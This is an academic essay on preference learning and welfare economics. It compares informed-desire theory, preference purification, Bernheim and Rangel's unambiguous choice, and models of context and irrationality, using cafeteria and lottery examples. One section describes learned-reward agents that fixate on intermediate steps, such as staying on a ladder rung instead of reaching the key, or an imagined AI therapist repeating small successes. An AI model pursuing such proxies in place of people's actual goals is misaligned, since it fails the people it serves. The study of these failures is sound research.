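Suppose the chatbot tells the novelist the truth about her book. She may learn that the middle chapters drag and rewrite them, because she still wants to write a good novel. The criticism has then corrected a belief about how to get what she wanted. But she may instead find that she no longer wants to write at all, in which case the criticism has changed what she wants.

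A designer who removes a person's errors keeps fixed the things that person wants for their own sake, her ends, and works out which choice would serve them best. An informed-desire theorist asks what the person would want once she had taken in the facts, which may give her new ends or remove old ones. The argument that preference learners contain an informed-desire theory equates these two operations.

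Removing a person's errors and informing her can favour different lunches. Under Model B, the customer's only error is that she imagines the pleasures of eating too weakly a day ahead. Without that error, she would value the doughnut at 6 and the salad at 4. Now suppose she has never thought about how the café makes its doughnuts, and that seeing the fat in the kitchen would cut her pleasure from 10 to 5. If informed, she would value the doughnut at 5 − 4 = 1 and the salad still at 4, so she would want the salad. Under Model A, the two operations agree. Removing her error favours the salad by 4 to 2, and showing her the kitchen as well favours it by 4 to −3.

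Not knowing about the fat would itself be an error if she already refused to eat animal fat and thought the café used vegetable oil. But this customer has no false belief or earlier wish about the fat. Learning about it makes her like doughnuts less, rather than showing her that the doughnut was a poor means to something she wanted.

Informed-desire theorists may also disagree about her. By Harsanyi's definition, she truly prefers the salad if the fat is a relevant fact. Railton would ask what her informed counterpart would want for someone who has not seen the kitchen and will therefore enjoy the doughnut at the full 10. The counterpart will pick the doughnut if she cares only about how lunch feels.

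The learner that Evans and colleagues built can only remove errors. Its utility function U stays the same when a designer replaces the walker's beliefs with the truth, so better information changes where she walks but never how much she likes noodles. To infer informed desires in Harsanyi's sense, the learner would also need information about how U changes as people learn things, which a record of someone's walks to lunch does not contain.

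### The inner rational agent

Economists have a similar method, which Hausman calls preference purification. When a person's choices are inconsistent, they try to reconstruct the preferences she would have acted on if nothing had distorted her reasoning, and use those to judge how well off she is. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, which includes inattention, poor memory and weak will. They object that the method relies on the inner agent's preferences although nobody offers a psychological account of that agent.

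Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply to Hausman in *'On the Econ within'* that they don't accuse anyone of literally believing in an inner agent. They use the term for a capacity that a person is assumed to have: if she reasoned without error, she would form consistent preferences that did not depend on irrelevant features of the situation.

One of their examples is a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers chose unhealthy snacks more often when asked in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than when asked after lunch. The time of day they are asked is hardly a reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't settle whether choosing the apple or choosing the Mars bar was the mistake. Infante and colleagues explain both choices by attention, as Sugden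 does with his eye-level shoppers, so neither has to count as an error.

The economic method closest to a preference learner comes from Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. They imagine a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The physician fits a model that includes the patient's biases, then sets the biases to zero and follows what remains, much as a designer might set the discount rate k to zero. Infante and colleagues try the method on a famous puzzle about risk, the Allais paradox. The statistician Leonard Savage presented it as a lottery with 100 tickets:

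| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Expected utility theory, which economists usually take as the standard of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of x, we can compare the gambles by weighting each utility by its probability. Gamble 1 has a higher expected utility than Gamble 2 only if 1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so x must be below 1.1. Gamble 4 has a higher expected utility than Gamble 3 only if 0.1x > 0.11, so x must be above 1.1.

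Bleichrodt and his co-authors describe such choices with cumulative prospect theory, in which each probability p has a decision weight w(p) that need not rise evenly with p. These made-up weights have a typical shape: w(0.10) = 0.19, w(0.11) = 0.20, w(0.99) = 0.91 and w(1) = 1. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.09 to the weight, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.01. With x at 1.2, Gamble 1 is worth 1 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.95. Gamble 3 is worth 0.20 and Gamble 4 is worth 1.2 × 0.19 = 0.23. The model therefore reproduces both popular choices, Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.

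To remove the bias, the physician keeps x at 1.2 and puts the real probabilities back. Gamble 2 then has a higher expected utility than Gamble 1 (1.01 to 1), and Gamble 4 beats Gamble 3, so the person's mistake was to take the certain half-million. But an x of 1.08 also reproduces both of her choices. With that value and the real probabilities, Gamble 1 beats Gamble 2 and Gamble 3 beats Gamble 4, so her mistake was to choose Gamble 4. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, doubts that the utility function, which the physician's correction relies on, measures what the method's proponents intend, even if expected utility theory is the right standard and prospect theory describes people accurately.

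Savage made both popular choices when he first saw the problem. He then noticed that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble in a pair is chosen, so he asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He would not, and he concluded that he had been wrong to choose Gamble 4. Infante and colleagues do not object to his reflections, but they see no reason to think these lead to the uniquely correct answer.

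They also ask what the supposed error in reasoning is. People who make the popular choices behave as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities, but the experimenter has just told them the probabilities, and anyone asked the chance of a 1 per cent event would say 1 per cent. The same question applies to a hyperbolic discounter. A curve can fit her choices without describing how she reasons, so setting k to zero may not correct any mistake she made.

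### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Perhaps a perfect reasoner would always arrive at consistent preferences, even if ordinary people don't. Infante and colleagues test this idea with an imaginary man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact. In all other respects he is like Joe, an ordinary customer who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter, and would pay slightly more to do so.

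SuperReasoner knows that an item's position is no reason to value it more. He also knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Knowing this may still not settle how much health matters to him compared with enjoyment, and if it doesn't, he has no overall preference between cake and fruit. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following it.

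Thoma thinks rationality may require SuperReasoner to settle on one ranking and keep to it, because an inconsistent chooser can lose money through a series of swaps. But she agrees with Sugden that this doesn't help economists who want to know about Joe. If SuperReasoner has to pick a ranking arbitrarily, we may have no way of finding out which one he would pick. Even if we did find out, Joe's own wants would be no more definite.

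A reward function that scores only food and money cannot represent the choices of someone like SuperReasoner. Let c > 0 be what the small extra price is worth to him. He buys the cake at the extra price when it is at the front, so r(cake) − c > r(fruit). He does the same with the fruit when it is at the front, so r(fruit) − c > r(cake). Adding these gives −2c > 0, which is impossible. A learner with such a reward function must therefore model his choices with a bias towards prominent items, like the default in Xing's model of attention, and will remove that bias before ranking the foods. If Infante and colleagues are right, the learner will have corrected for an error he did not make.

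### Whose preferences are they?

Thoma turns the criticism into a dilemma. A latent preference could be an actual state of the person's mind that her choices don't reveal, or a hypothetical preference that she would have under better conditions. Thoma argues that neither is adequate if the aim is to defer to the person's own view of her interests.

If latent preferences are ones people actually have, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement. That is believable about an addict who is trying to quit, but not about most people who make the popular choices in the Allais paradox, since they may have no contrary judgement.

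If latent preferences are hypothetical, they may be unrelated to what the person now wants. Thoma imagines that if she knew all publicly available information, she would always prefer doing something else to reading or learning. That preference is no evidence about whether reading is in her interest now, while she is still ignorant of most of that information. She notes that philosophers make the same criticism of informed-desire theories. Fumagalli quotes a stronger version from the economist Tyler Cowen, who holds that a self with a radically different brain is a different individual and cannot judge Cowen's welfare.

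Railton's theory avoids the problem raised by the reading example because his informed person chooses on behalf of her uninformed self, who still has plenty to learn. An economist who reports what the informed person would choose for her informed self can't use this defence.

Thoma avoids this problem with the same rule she applies to the cafeteria customer, which corrects a person's choice of means but not her ends. The resulting preference is still hypothetical, but it is the person's own in that it follows from what she already wants. Her wish to read then survives, and so does the customer's liking for doughnuts, unless the customer happens to visit the kitchen. On this point, Evans and colleagues' learner is closer to Thoma's proposal than to Harsanyi's.

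Fixed ends can still be too vague to determine a choice. Thoma's customer wants a snack that is healthy, tasty and cheap, but each of the three on offer lacks a different one of these merits. If a snack's score is the sum of the weights of its merits, the best snack is the one that lacks the merit she cares about least. If there is no fact about which merit that is, there is no fact about which snack is best. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) observes that economists model people as if their attitudes were precise, when they are often fuzzy.

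The uncertainty in a preference learner is usually about which precise utility function a person has. A probability of 0.59 that Beth prefers the café, for example, reflects uncertainty about which function is hers. As data accumulate, the learner will assign more probability to one function, even if Beth's wants remain vague.

### Purification without an inner agent

Hausman agrees that there are no inner rational agents but denies that purification needs them. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can infer from these ordinary facts that his preference, without the flaws, is for fruit.

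In Infante and colleagues' fuller version of the story, Joe cares about his health but also thinks that life's small pleasures matter and that people can stick to their resolutions too rigidly. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets the cake. But if he were in the cafeteria without enough money for the cake, he would regret having to eat the fruit. Asking him which situation brings out his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on which situation he is in. This seems a good reply to anyone who relies on a single regret. A learner could use Joe's regrets as data, but its designer would have to decide how much weight to give each.

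Hausman also suggests presenting the options without bias. Infante and colleagues respond by pointing to preference reversal, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Neither way of asking is obviously biased. Preference learners may face the same difficulty, since a designer can ask raters either to pick the better of two answers or to score each one.

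The philosopher Lukas Beck gives purification a different basis by distinguishing two meanings of "rational". Procedural rationality concerns how a person arrived at her attitudes, for instance by reasoning correctly. Structural rationality concerns only whether her beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together. Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if she were structurally rational but her attitudes were otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. This definition does not require a hidden reasoner to have produced those preferences. Fumagalli defends informed preferences in a similar way, pointing out that requiring preferences to be informed and consistent implies nothing about the psychological process behind them.

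Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires him to choose the fruit, which he is free to do, but he intends to have the cake. He could resolve this conflict by giving up the cake, or equally well by giving up his goal of staying healthy. Beck admits that several repairs may be equally close to the person's actual attitudes. To break the tie, he would appeal to other evidence about welfare, such as the common view that health is usually good for people. A designer who does the same relies on a view about what is good for Joe.

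Preference learners already do something like what Beck describes. Say Joe compares each pair of three snacks ten times. He picks fruit over cake 7 times, cake over crisps 7 times and crisps over fruit 6 times, so his majority preferences form a cycle. When all pairs come up equally often, the comparison formula ranks options by their total wins, here 11 for fruit, 10 for cake and 9 for crisps. This ranking is consistent because it overrules his narrowest majority, crisps over fruit. If he had picked crisps over fruit 7 times, all three snacks would tie at 10 wins, and three different rankings would be equally close to his choices on Beck's definition.

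Beck can also answer Thoma's worry about hypothetical preferences, because he treats preferences only as evidence of what is good for a person, and evidence about her need not be a state of her mind. Requiring the purified version to stay close to the actual person excludes the woman who knows everything and has stopped reading, since a person can become consistent without acquiring that many new beliefs.

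But a consistent person can be badly informed. Ron's attitudes may fit together perfectly even though he wants the wrong medication for his pneumonia. Beck therefore also requires that preferences rest on the relevant facts, which again raises the question of what information may do to a person's ends.

Fumagalli's informed preferences, unlike ideal ones, meet that condition without requiring omniscience. He would also accept a range of values where no single figure is justified. In a coffee-mug experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. If one person showed both valuations, an assistant could assume that she would be better off with $10 than with the mug, and leave open whether $5 would be better for her than the mug. Designers could build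 this into a learner by having it keep a set of reward functions and act only where those functions agree, in which case it would leave the choice between cake and fruit to Joe.

But even modest information can change a person's ends. Information about the fat in the kitchen is accurate and concerns an available option, and she can learn it in a minute. Fumagalli's informed preferences and a learner with a fixed U can therefore lead to different conclusions about the doughnut, even though neither requires an inner agent.

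Infante and colleagues offer a less ambitious description of purification. Economists who model where unemployed people live have to assign one home to someone with two, without claiming that it is his real home. An economist could make inconsistent preferences consistent in the same way, which they call regularisation. Sugden recommends it partly because public decision-makers then make their own value judgements openly, instead of presenting them as discoveries about what people truly prefer. Regularisation fairly describes what the comparison formula does to Joe's circular preferences among snacks. A designer who accepts this description can keep her program, but she can no longer tell customers that the assistant overruled them in favour of their own real preferences.

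### When a learner mistakes means for ends

All of this assumes that a learner can tell what a person wants for its own sake. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) points out that an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

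Learners that compare short clips of behaviour usually score a clip by adding up the rewards within it. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. A viewer who cares only about winning at chess will prefer a clip in which the program takes the queen, and the learner may conclude that she values taking queens. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, instead use the score

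rewards within the clip + V(the state in which the clip ends),

where V is how well the viewer expects things to go from there, whether or not she is right.

To see what V adds, suppose the woman gives the taste of the vegetables 1 and the taste of the ice cream 3. She values the future she expects after eating the vegetables at 5 and the future she expects after the ice cream at 2, so the vegetables win by 6 to 5 and she picks them 73 per cent of the time. A learner without V infers that vegetables are better in themselves by 1. Now suppose that, unknown to her, the café fries its vegetables in butter, so her future would be worth 2 either way. If she knew this, she would want the ice cream, by 5 to 3. A learner that keeps V separate can make this correction. The learner without V will keep serving vegetables however many false beliefs its designer removes, because it has recorded them as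 good in themselves.

Clips that end in the same state are especially useful because V cancels out. If both dishes were equally healthy, she would pick the ice cream 88 per cent of the time, which would make it clear that she eats vegetables for her health.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, a learner that fits both quantities to a person's preferences between clips recovers her goals even if her beliefs are false. They tried the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same goal from each. It took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

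That is a lot of comparisons for 25 squares. One axiom also requires the person to expect each clip to have only a temporary effect on the future, which is reasonable for a robot's next three steps but not for a choice of career. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the method, because the method assumes that people add up rewards and expectations in a particular way, with only random error.

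If designers leave V out, the damage can be large. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people judge single steps partly by what they expect to follow, the usual method can learn V in place of the reward. In their small example, an agent waits in a neutral state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability, for example 1 in 100, and reaches a stepping stone with a reward of -1. From there it can go on to a goal with a reward of, say, 20, after which it returns to the neutral state. Pursuing the goal gives an average reward of about 0.19 per step.

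Suppose the learner has mistakenly given the stepping stone a reward of 1, a twentieth of the goal's. Staying on it then appears to earn 1 per step, compared with about 0.21 for pursuing the goal. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually loses 1 per step, the worst possible result.

In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward similarly stayed on the top rung of a ladder indefinitely instead of continuing to the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that had learned to value the one-minute successes might keep producing them without ever curing a patient.

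Separating ends from means would not show which model fits the customer's choice at lunch. Under both Model A and Model B, the customer at the counter assigns 10 to eating the doughnut and −4 to the afternoon she expects. V would be −4 whether she accurately foresees a discomfort of 4 or gives half weight to a discomfort of 8. The designer would need separate evidence about the afternoon and an assumption about how she weighs it.

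The case of the fat in the kitchen is harder still, because seeing the fat lowers the value the customer places on eating a doughnut for its own sake from 10 to 5. A designer could estimate how large such changes usually are by showing the kitchen to some customers and not to others, but would still have to decide whether the assistant should use the 10 or the 5 for a customer who has never seen it.

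## Can mistakes be identified without a prior view of what is good for the person?

A designer who doesn't want to choose between the 10 and the 5 could build an assistant that follows the customer's choices where they agree with one another and leaves options unranked where those choices conflict. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a similar method for judging public policies. It is probably the most careful attempt to work from people's choices without first deciding what they really want.

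### Unambiguous choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel replace preference with a relation called unambiguous choice. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. Thoma illustrates this with a cafeteria customer who never takes liquorice, wherever the staff put it, but switches between chocolate and bananas depending on their positions. The method ranks chocolate and bananas above liquorice but does not rank them against each other.

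Bernheim proves in a 2016 restatement of the method that no other criterion meets these requirements:

- It never goes round in a circle, ranking an apple above a pear, a pear above a banana and a banana above an apple.
- If a person never chooses y when x is available, it ranks x above y.
- If she chose y in a situation that the economist accepts as reliable, it ranks nothing else on offer above y. (Otherwise her choice was a mistake, and the economist should have discarded it at the start.)

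The core of the proof is that a criterion cannot rank x above y if she has reliably chosen y over x, because that would make her choice a mistake, which the list rules out. So it can rank x above y only if she never chooses y when x is available, and in that case the list requires it to rank x above y.

Bernheim lets an economist discard a choice as a mistake only if the person's idea of the options conflicts with information she has, and she would choose differently in a setting where she understood them. Suppose Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Regret alone is not enough to show a mistake, because if she opens the box and says only that apples would have made her happier, she may have changed her mind. The economist has evidence that she misunderstood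 her options if she says she had forgotten about the pears.

This definition avoids a circle that Bernheim finds in much of behavioural welfare economics, where economists identify mistakes by their conflict with true preferences and infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. It also allows economists to identify mistakes with ordinary tests. In one of Bernheim's illustrations, Norman can buy a $10 investment that grows by 6 per cent a day for 15 days, or a promise of $24 in 15 days, which is worth the same. If Norman would pay less for the first and also fails a test on compound interest, the economist discards that price and keeps the other, without needing an opinion about how much Norman ought to save.

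Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used pairs of this kind to evaluate a lesson in personal finance. The lesson improved people's understanding of compound interest and moved their valuations in the expected direction, but on the whole their decisions were no better. People had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson whether or not they had been undervaluing the investments. An evaluator who assumed that people should value such investments more highly would have called the lesson a success.

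The test is demanding, though. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when the shelf price includes sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till, and concluded that shoppers make mistakes when the tax is not displayed. Bernheim objects that shoppers leaving the shop knew what the taxes were. The label may have drawn their attention to the tax without telling them anything new.

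The method gives no ranking for the customer who orders a salad and then takes a doughnut. She has chosen each lunch when the other was available, and if she knows what both are like, the economist can discard neither choice. Price differences allow a ranking in some cases. Suppose that a pound is worth 1 on the scale used in Models A and B, that she counts it in full whenever she chooses, and that she makes no random slips. The doughnut is ahead by 2 at the counter and behind by 1 a day earlier. If it costs over £2 more than the salad, she picks the salad on both occasions, and if it is over £1 cheaper, she picks the doughnut on both. The lunches remain unranked when the price difference is between these two points.

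The method can still be useful despite such gaps. Bernheim describes a study of American pension plans that enrol workers at a default contribution rate unless they opt out. Workers act as if opting out were a large burden, though in other settings, such as deciding a day in advance, the apparent burden might be very small. The best default depended surprisingly little on which setting the economist used to judge welfare.

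A designer could not store these results in an ordinary reward function, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) mentions a test that distinguishes unranked options from equal ones. If the two lunches were equally good, a small improvement to either would put it ahead. The customer still takes the doughnut at the counter when the salad is 50p cheaper, so the lunches were not equally good.

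Another difficulty is that more data makes the method less able to rank anything, because A ranks above B only if the person never picks B. Under the comparison formula, someone for whom A scores 5 points more than B still picks B about once in 150 choices. The chance that she has never picked B is roughly even after 100 choices and about 1 in 800 after 1,000. An economist can dismiss the rare picks of B as slips, but only by making an assumption about noise, as a preference learner does.

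### What the method takes for granted

Under Bernheim's definition, the customer arguably makes a mistake in Model B, but she makes none in Model A. In Model B, she underestimates a day ahead how much she will enjoy eating. If she predicts a pleasure of 5 and then reports 10, despite having eaten plenty of doughnuts before, an economist could argue that she misread her options when she ordered. The economist would then set aside the order and use only her choice at the counter, which favours the doughnut. In Model A, she knows exactly how sluggish she will feel and gives it half weight. This isn't a misreading, so an economist who was certain of Model A would still leave the lunches unranked.

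Bernheim defends this result. Economists often treat impatience as a bias and judge people by their long-run plans, but one could equally say that people are happiest when they live in the moment and that they over-intellectualise when they plan. He wonders whether the usual view is just "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them". He makes an exception for drug addiction, where he and Rangel cite evidence that drugs disrupt the brain mechanism that learns which cues predict rewards.

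Refusing to correct impatience still takes a position on well-being, and hedonists have reason to reject Bernheim's method as a whole. Alice understands the offer of the experience machine and declines it every time, so Bernheim's requirements rank life outside the machine above life inside it. A hedonist thinks that ranking is wrong if she would feel better inside. Bernheim explicitly assumes that each person is the best arbiter of her own well-being, provided she understands her options. A hedonist could accept this as a rule of thumb but not as a requirement on every welfare criterion.

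Sugden instead objects that the method resembles preference purification with some gaps in the ranking. Thoma replies that the method needs no hidden ranking in the person's head. The person may have desires about features of the options, such as taste and price, that are too imprecise to settle every comparison, in which case the gaps describe her preferences accurately.

Bernheim also has to say what the options are. Norman picks a sandwich or a salad for next week's meeting depending on whether he has just eaten. His choices look inconsistent if he cares only about the food. But he might also care about what he orders and when. A salad ordered before lunch and one ordered after it would then be different options, and his choices would be consistent. Bernheim recommends assuming that people don't care about the circumstances of choosing, since otherwise a planner could not infer from their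 choices which lunch to send. This is a sensible working rule, but it is justified by what the analysis requires, not by what Norman actually cares about.

### Who decides what is context?

In 2026, the economists Guilhem Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev published a framework that makes this step explicit. They describe an option by its properties, which they classify in three ways. Motivating properties influence the person's choice, known properties are ones she is aware of, and relevant properties determine whether the option is better for her. In their example, a voter is considering a politician called Smith, whose team of supporters boosts his visibility on social media.

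| Property of Smith | Motivating | Known to the voter | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrist agenda | yes | yes | yes |
| Visibility on social media | yes | no | no |
| Manipulation of social media | no | no | yes |
| Boldness | no | yes | no |

The context is whatever motivates the voter but is not relevant, which here is Smith's visibility. The theorist decides what is relevant. She may think that manipulation shows Smith to be untrustworthy, while the voter sees it as ordinary campaigning.

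Lecouteux and Mitrouchev then state three values that a theorist might hold about choice and welfare:

- Normative individualism: an option can be better for a person only if she would choose it over the alternative in some context, and it must be better if she would choose it in every context.
- Normative context-independence: what is better for her is the same in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context.

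If the customer's choices never varied with context, as economists long assumed, individualism would imply both consumer sovereignty and context-independence. But her choice of lunch does vary. Consumer sovereignty then implies that the salad is better for her the day before and the doughnut is better at the counter. Context-independence requires one answer for both occasions, so a theorist has to give up one of these two values. Individualism doesn't settle which, because the customer chooses each lunch in some context but neither in every context.

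Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment on an imaginary "Asian disease" shows how strongly wording can influence choices. The disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 subjects chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent took the sure option. Another 155 subjects read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Here 22 per cent took the sure option. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the subjects would have answered differently had they read the other version.

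A learner that fitted the comparison formula to the first group's answers would score the sure option 0.9 above the gamble. It would score the sure option 1.3 below the gamble if fitted to the second group's answers, and 0.1 below if fitted to both groups' answers together. The subjects were choosing for other people, so their answers aren't evidence about their own good, but a patient choosing between treatments could be swayed in the same way. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev see no way for a theorist to know in advance whether someone ought to play safe or gamble.

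They also point out that combining one person's choices across contexts resembles an election in which each context is a voter. A designer might want a rule that produces a consistent ranking from any set of votes, puts x above y when every context does, and ranks x against y using only the choices between x and y. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, any such rule is a dictatorship. Here that means one context always decides, as happens when a designer always follows the advance order.

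The comparison formula avoids dictatorship by letting other options affect the ranking. When Joe compared snacks, fruit came first with 11 wins and crisps last with 9. If he had picked fruit over cake 4 times instead of 7, fruit would have had 8 wins and fallen below crisps, even though his choices between fruit and crisps would not have changed.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would rather investigate errors than define welfare. They keep individualism but replace consumer sovereignty with a weaker value, consumer autonomy. Under this value, a theorist may defer to a person's choice only if the person knows about every contextual influence on it. The voter fails this condition because he doesn't realise that Smith's visibility sways him. The person must also accept these influences, since an addict may know exactly what moves him and wish that it didn't. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest helping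 people find out whether they accept the influences by showing them how the choice looks from other contexts.

If the assistant tells the customer that she orders salads in advance and takes doughnuts at the counter, both choices then meet the knowledge condition, but they still conflict. The time of choosing also counts as an influence to tell her about only if the designer has already classified it as context, rather than as something she cares about.

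### Five gaps between behaviour and welfare

Kolmar (2026) argues in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* that this difficulty is general, and names five respects in which a person's behaviour does not settle what her welfare is. An example about lunch can illustrate each one.

- The partitioning of the alternative space concerns which differences make two options distinct. A customer who takes the doughnut only when it is at the front of the counter is inconsistent if a doughnut is a doughnut, but not if a doughnut at the front is a different option from a doughnut at the back.
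- The preference domain is what her preferences are about. They may cover only the food, or also her self-image and the charity that the colleague selling the doughnuts supports.
- The choice rule connects her preferences with what she does. She might take the best option, or the first that is good enough, or the best after halving everything in the future. Designers of preference learners call this the planner.
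- The social technology is presumably the set of arrangements through which her choice, together with other people's, leads to an outcome. If five friends split the bill equally, a £10 dish costs the one who orders it £2. An observer who doesn't know about the split will overestimate what the dish is worth to her.
- The phenomenological mapping from preferences to experience is what getting her way feels like. Two customers may want the doughnut equally and enjoy it very differently.

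Kolmar adds that people's choices are an even poorer guide when they have no experience of the options.

To fill these gaps, he argues, a theorist must decide what people ought to care about and what counts towards their welfare. So no version of the method can both rank outcomes and stay neutral on these questions. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion fits this claim well. It gives up rankings to stay neutral, but still relies on a premise about who is the best judge and a convenient assumption about what people don't care about.

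But some of the gaps can be filled without any view of what people ought to care about. Someone can find out that the friends are splitting the bill, and evidence about attention or memory may rule out some choice rules. The claim that such a view is needed is more convincing for the partition and the mapping to experience, because a complete description of the customer's behaviour and feelings would not settle whether the feelings or the choices should count.

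### Claims about wants and claims about the good

Kolmar goes further and holds that every workable version of the method contains claims about what is basically good for a person that are true whatever her attitudes are. Kolmar's "collapse thesis" is that economists who work from preferences are objectivists in practice, though they think of themselves as subjectivists, who take a person's good to depend on her own attitudes. If the thesis extends to preference learners, a designer who thinks she has adopted an informed-desire theory has adopted something closer to an objective list.

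One test of the thesis is what the designer would do if the person's attitudes turned out to be different. Suppose the designer assumes that the customer doesn't care where on the counter her doughnut comes from, but the customer explains that she takes food from the front to help the café sell it before it goes stale. The designer will drop the assumption, because it was a false claim about what the customer wants. An objective-list theorist who has set the weight on health to 3 won't change it on learning that the customer doesn't care about her health. By this test, many of the assumptions that fill Kolmar's gaps are claims about what the person wants.

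Other supposed mistakes can be identified only with a prior view of what is good for the person. For example, a designer might set the discount rate k to zero for everyone, then meet a customer who has thought the matter over and is content to care more about today than about next week. If the designer still keeps k at zero, she is treating equal concern for all times as good for the customer whatever the customer thinks, so the collapse thesis is right about her.

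Rules about which attitudes count are harder to classify. A designer might count only what people want when they are calm. This rule is independent of the customer's attitudes to the extent that the designer can't derive it from them, since the customer may trust her angry self more. But it still makes the customer's good depend on what she wants, so two calm customers with different tastes will get different lunches. Every desire theory needs a rule of this kind, even if it is only that all present desires count. If having such a rule made a theory objectivist, every desire theory would be objectivist, and the term would no longer distinguish Harsanyi's view from an objective-list theory.

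Kolmar could reply by appealing to the no-free-lunch theorem. The designer says she would revise her assumption if the customer's wants were different, but she interprets all of the customer's behaviour through that assumption, so no behaviour could force her to revise it. In practice, the assumption then works like a fixed claim about the customer's good. This is a good objection to a system that only watches people, but it is weaker against one that can ask the customer why she took the doughnut from the front. Even then, the designer must assume something about how far to believe the answer.

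It also matters how someone uses the assumption. In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, Mongin distinguishes evaluative statements from actual value judgements. An economist can report that the salad is better for the customer by the standard of her advance orders without endorsing that standard. But an assistant that cancels her doughnut order acts on that standard, so whoever built it needs some reason for choosing the standard, even if that reason is not a theory of well-being.

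### Noisy rationality is also an error model

Noisy rationality assumes that people are unbiased, though it can look like the neutral default in machine learning because it doesn't attribute any particular bias to them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much harm this assumption can do.

The researchers started with the equation that a perfect planner uses to value each state and changed one part at a time. Lowering the discount factor models a short-sighted person, and inflating the probability of good outcomes models an optimist. Other changes produced loss aversion, the illusion of control, and a tendency to judge an experience by its best moment. The researchers simulated people with each bias in small artificial worlds, choosing the true reward function from 64 candidates. A learner then watched the simulated people, and the researchers scored it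 by the probability it finally assigned to the true reward function.

When the simulated person had a systematic bias, a learner that assumed noisy rationality could do worse than one that ignored the data. This can happen because the score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, which heavily penalises confident errors. Lower scores are better. A learner that ignores the data and treats all 64 candidates as equally likely scores 4.2, while one that gives the truth a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.0001 the other half averages 4.7.

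In one of their grids, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the distance she considers. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that she values the nearby reward nearly as much as the larger one. It would make the same kind of mistake about Alice's walk into the doughnut shop.

A roughly correct error model was often enough to avoid the damage. Learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than learners that assumed noisy rationality. So did learners that modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting when the person could only look a limited number of steps ahead.

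Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the learner models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their priorities, so the learner could not tell four possible reward functions apart. Drivers who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The learner could in effect narrow the four possibilities to two by watching these drivers.

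The experiments had to use simulated people because scoring a learner requires knowing the person's true reward function. With real people, the experimenters would have to infer that function from behaviour or reports, and if their own assumptions about irrationality were wrong, they would never find out. The results show that a wrong error model does harm when the person's values are already known, but not which error model is right for a real customer.

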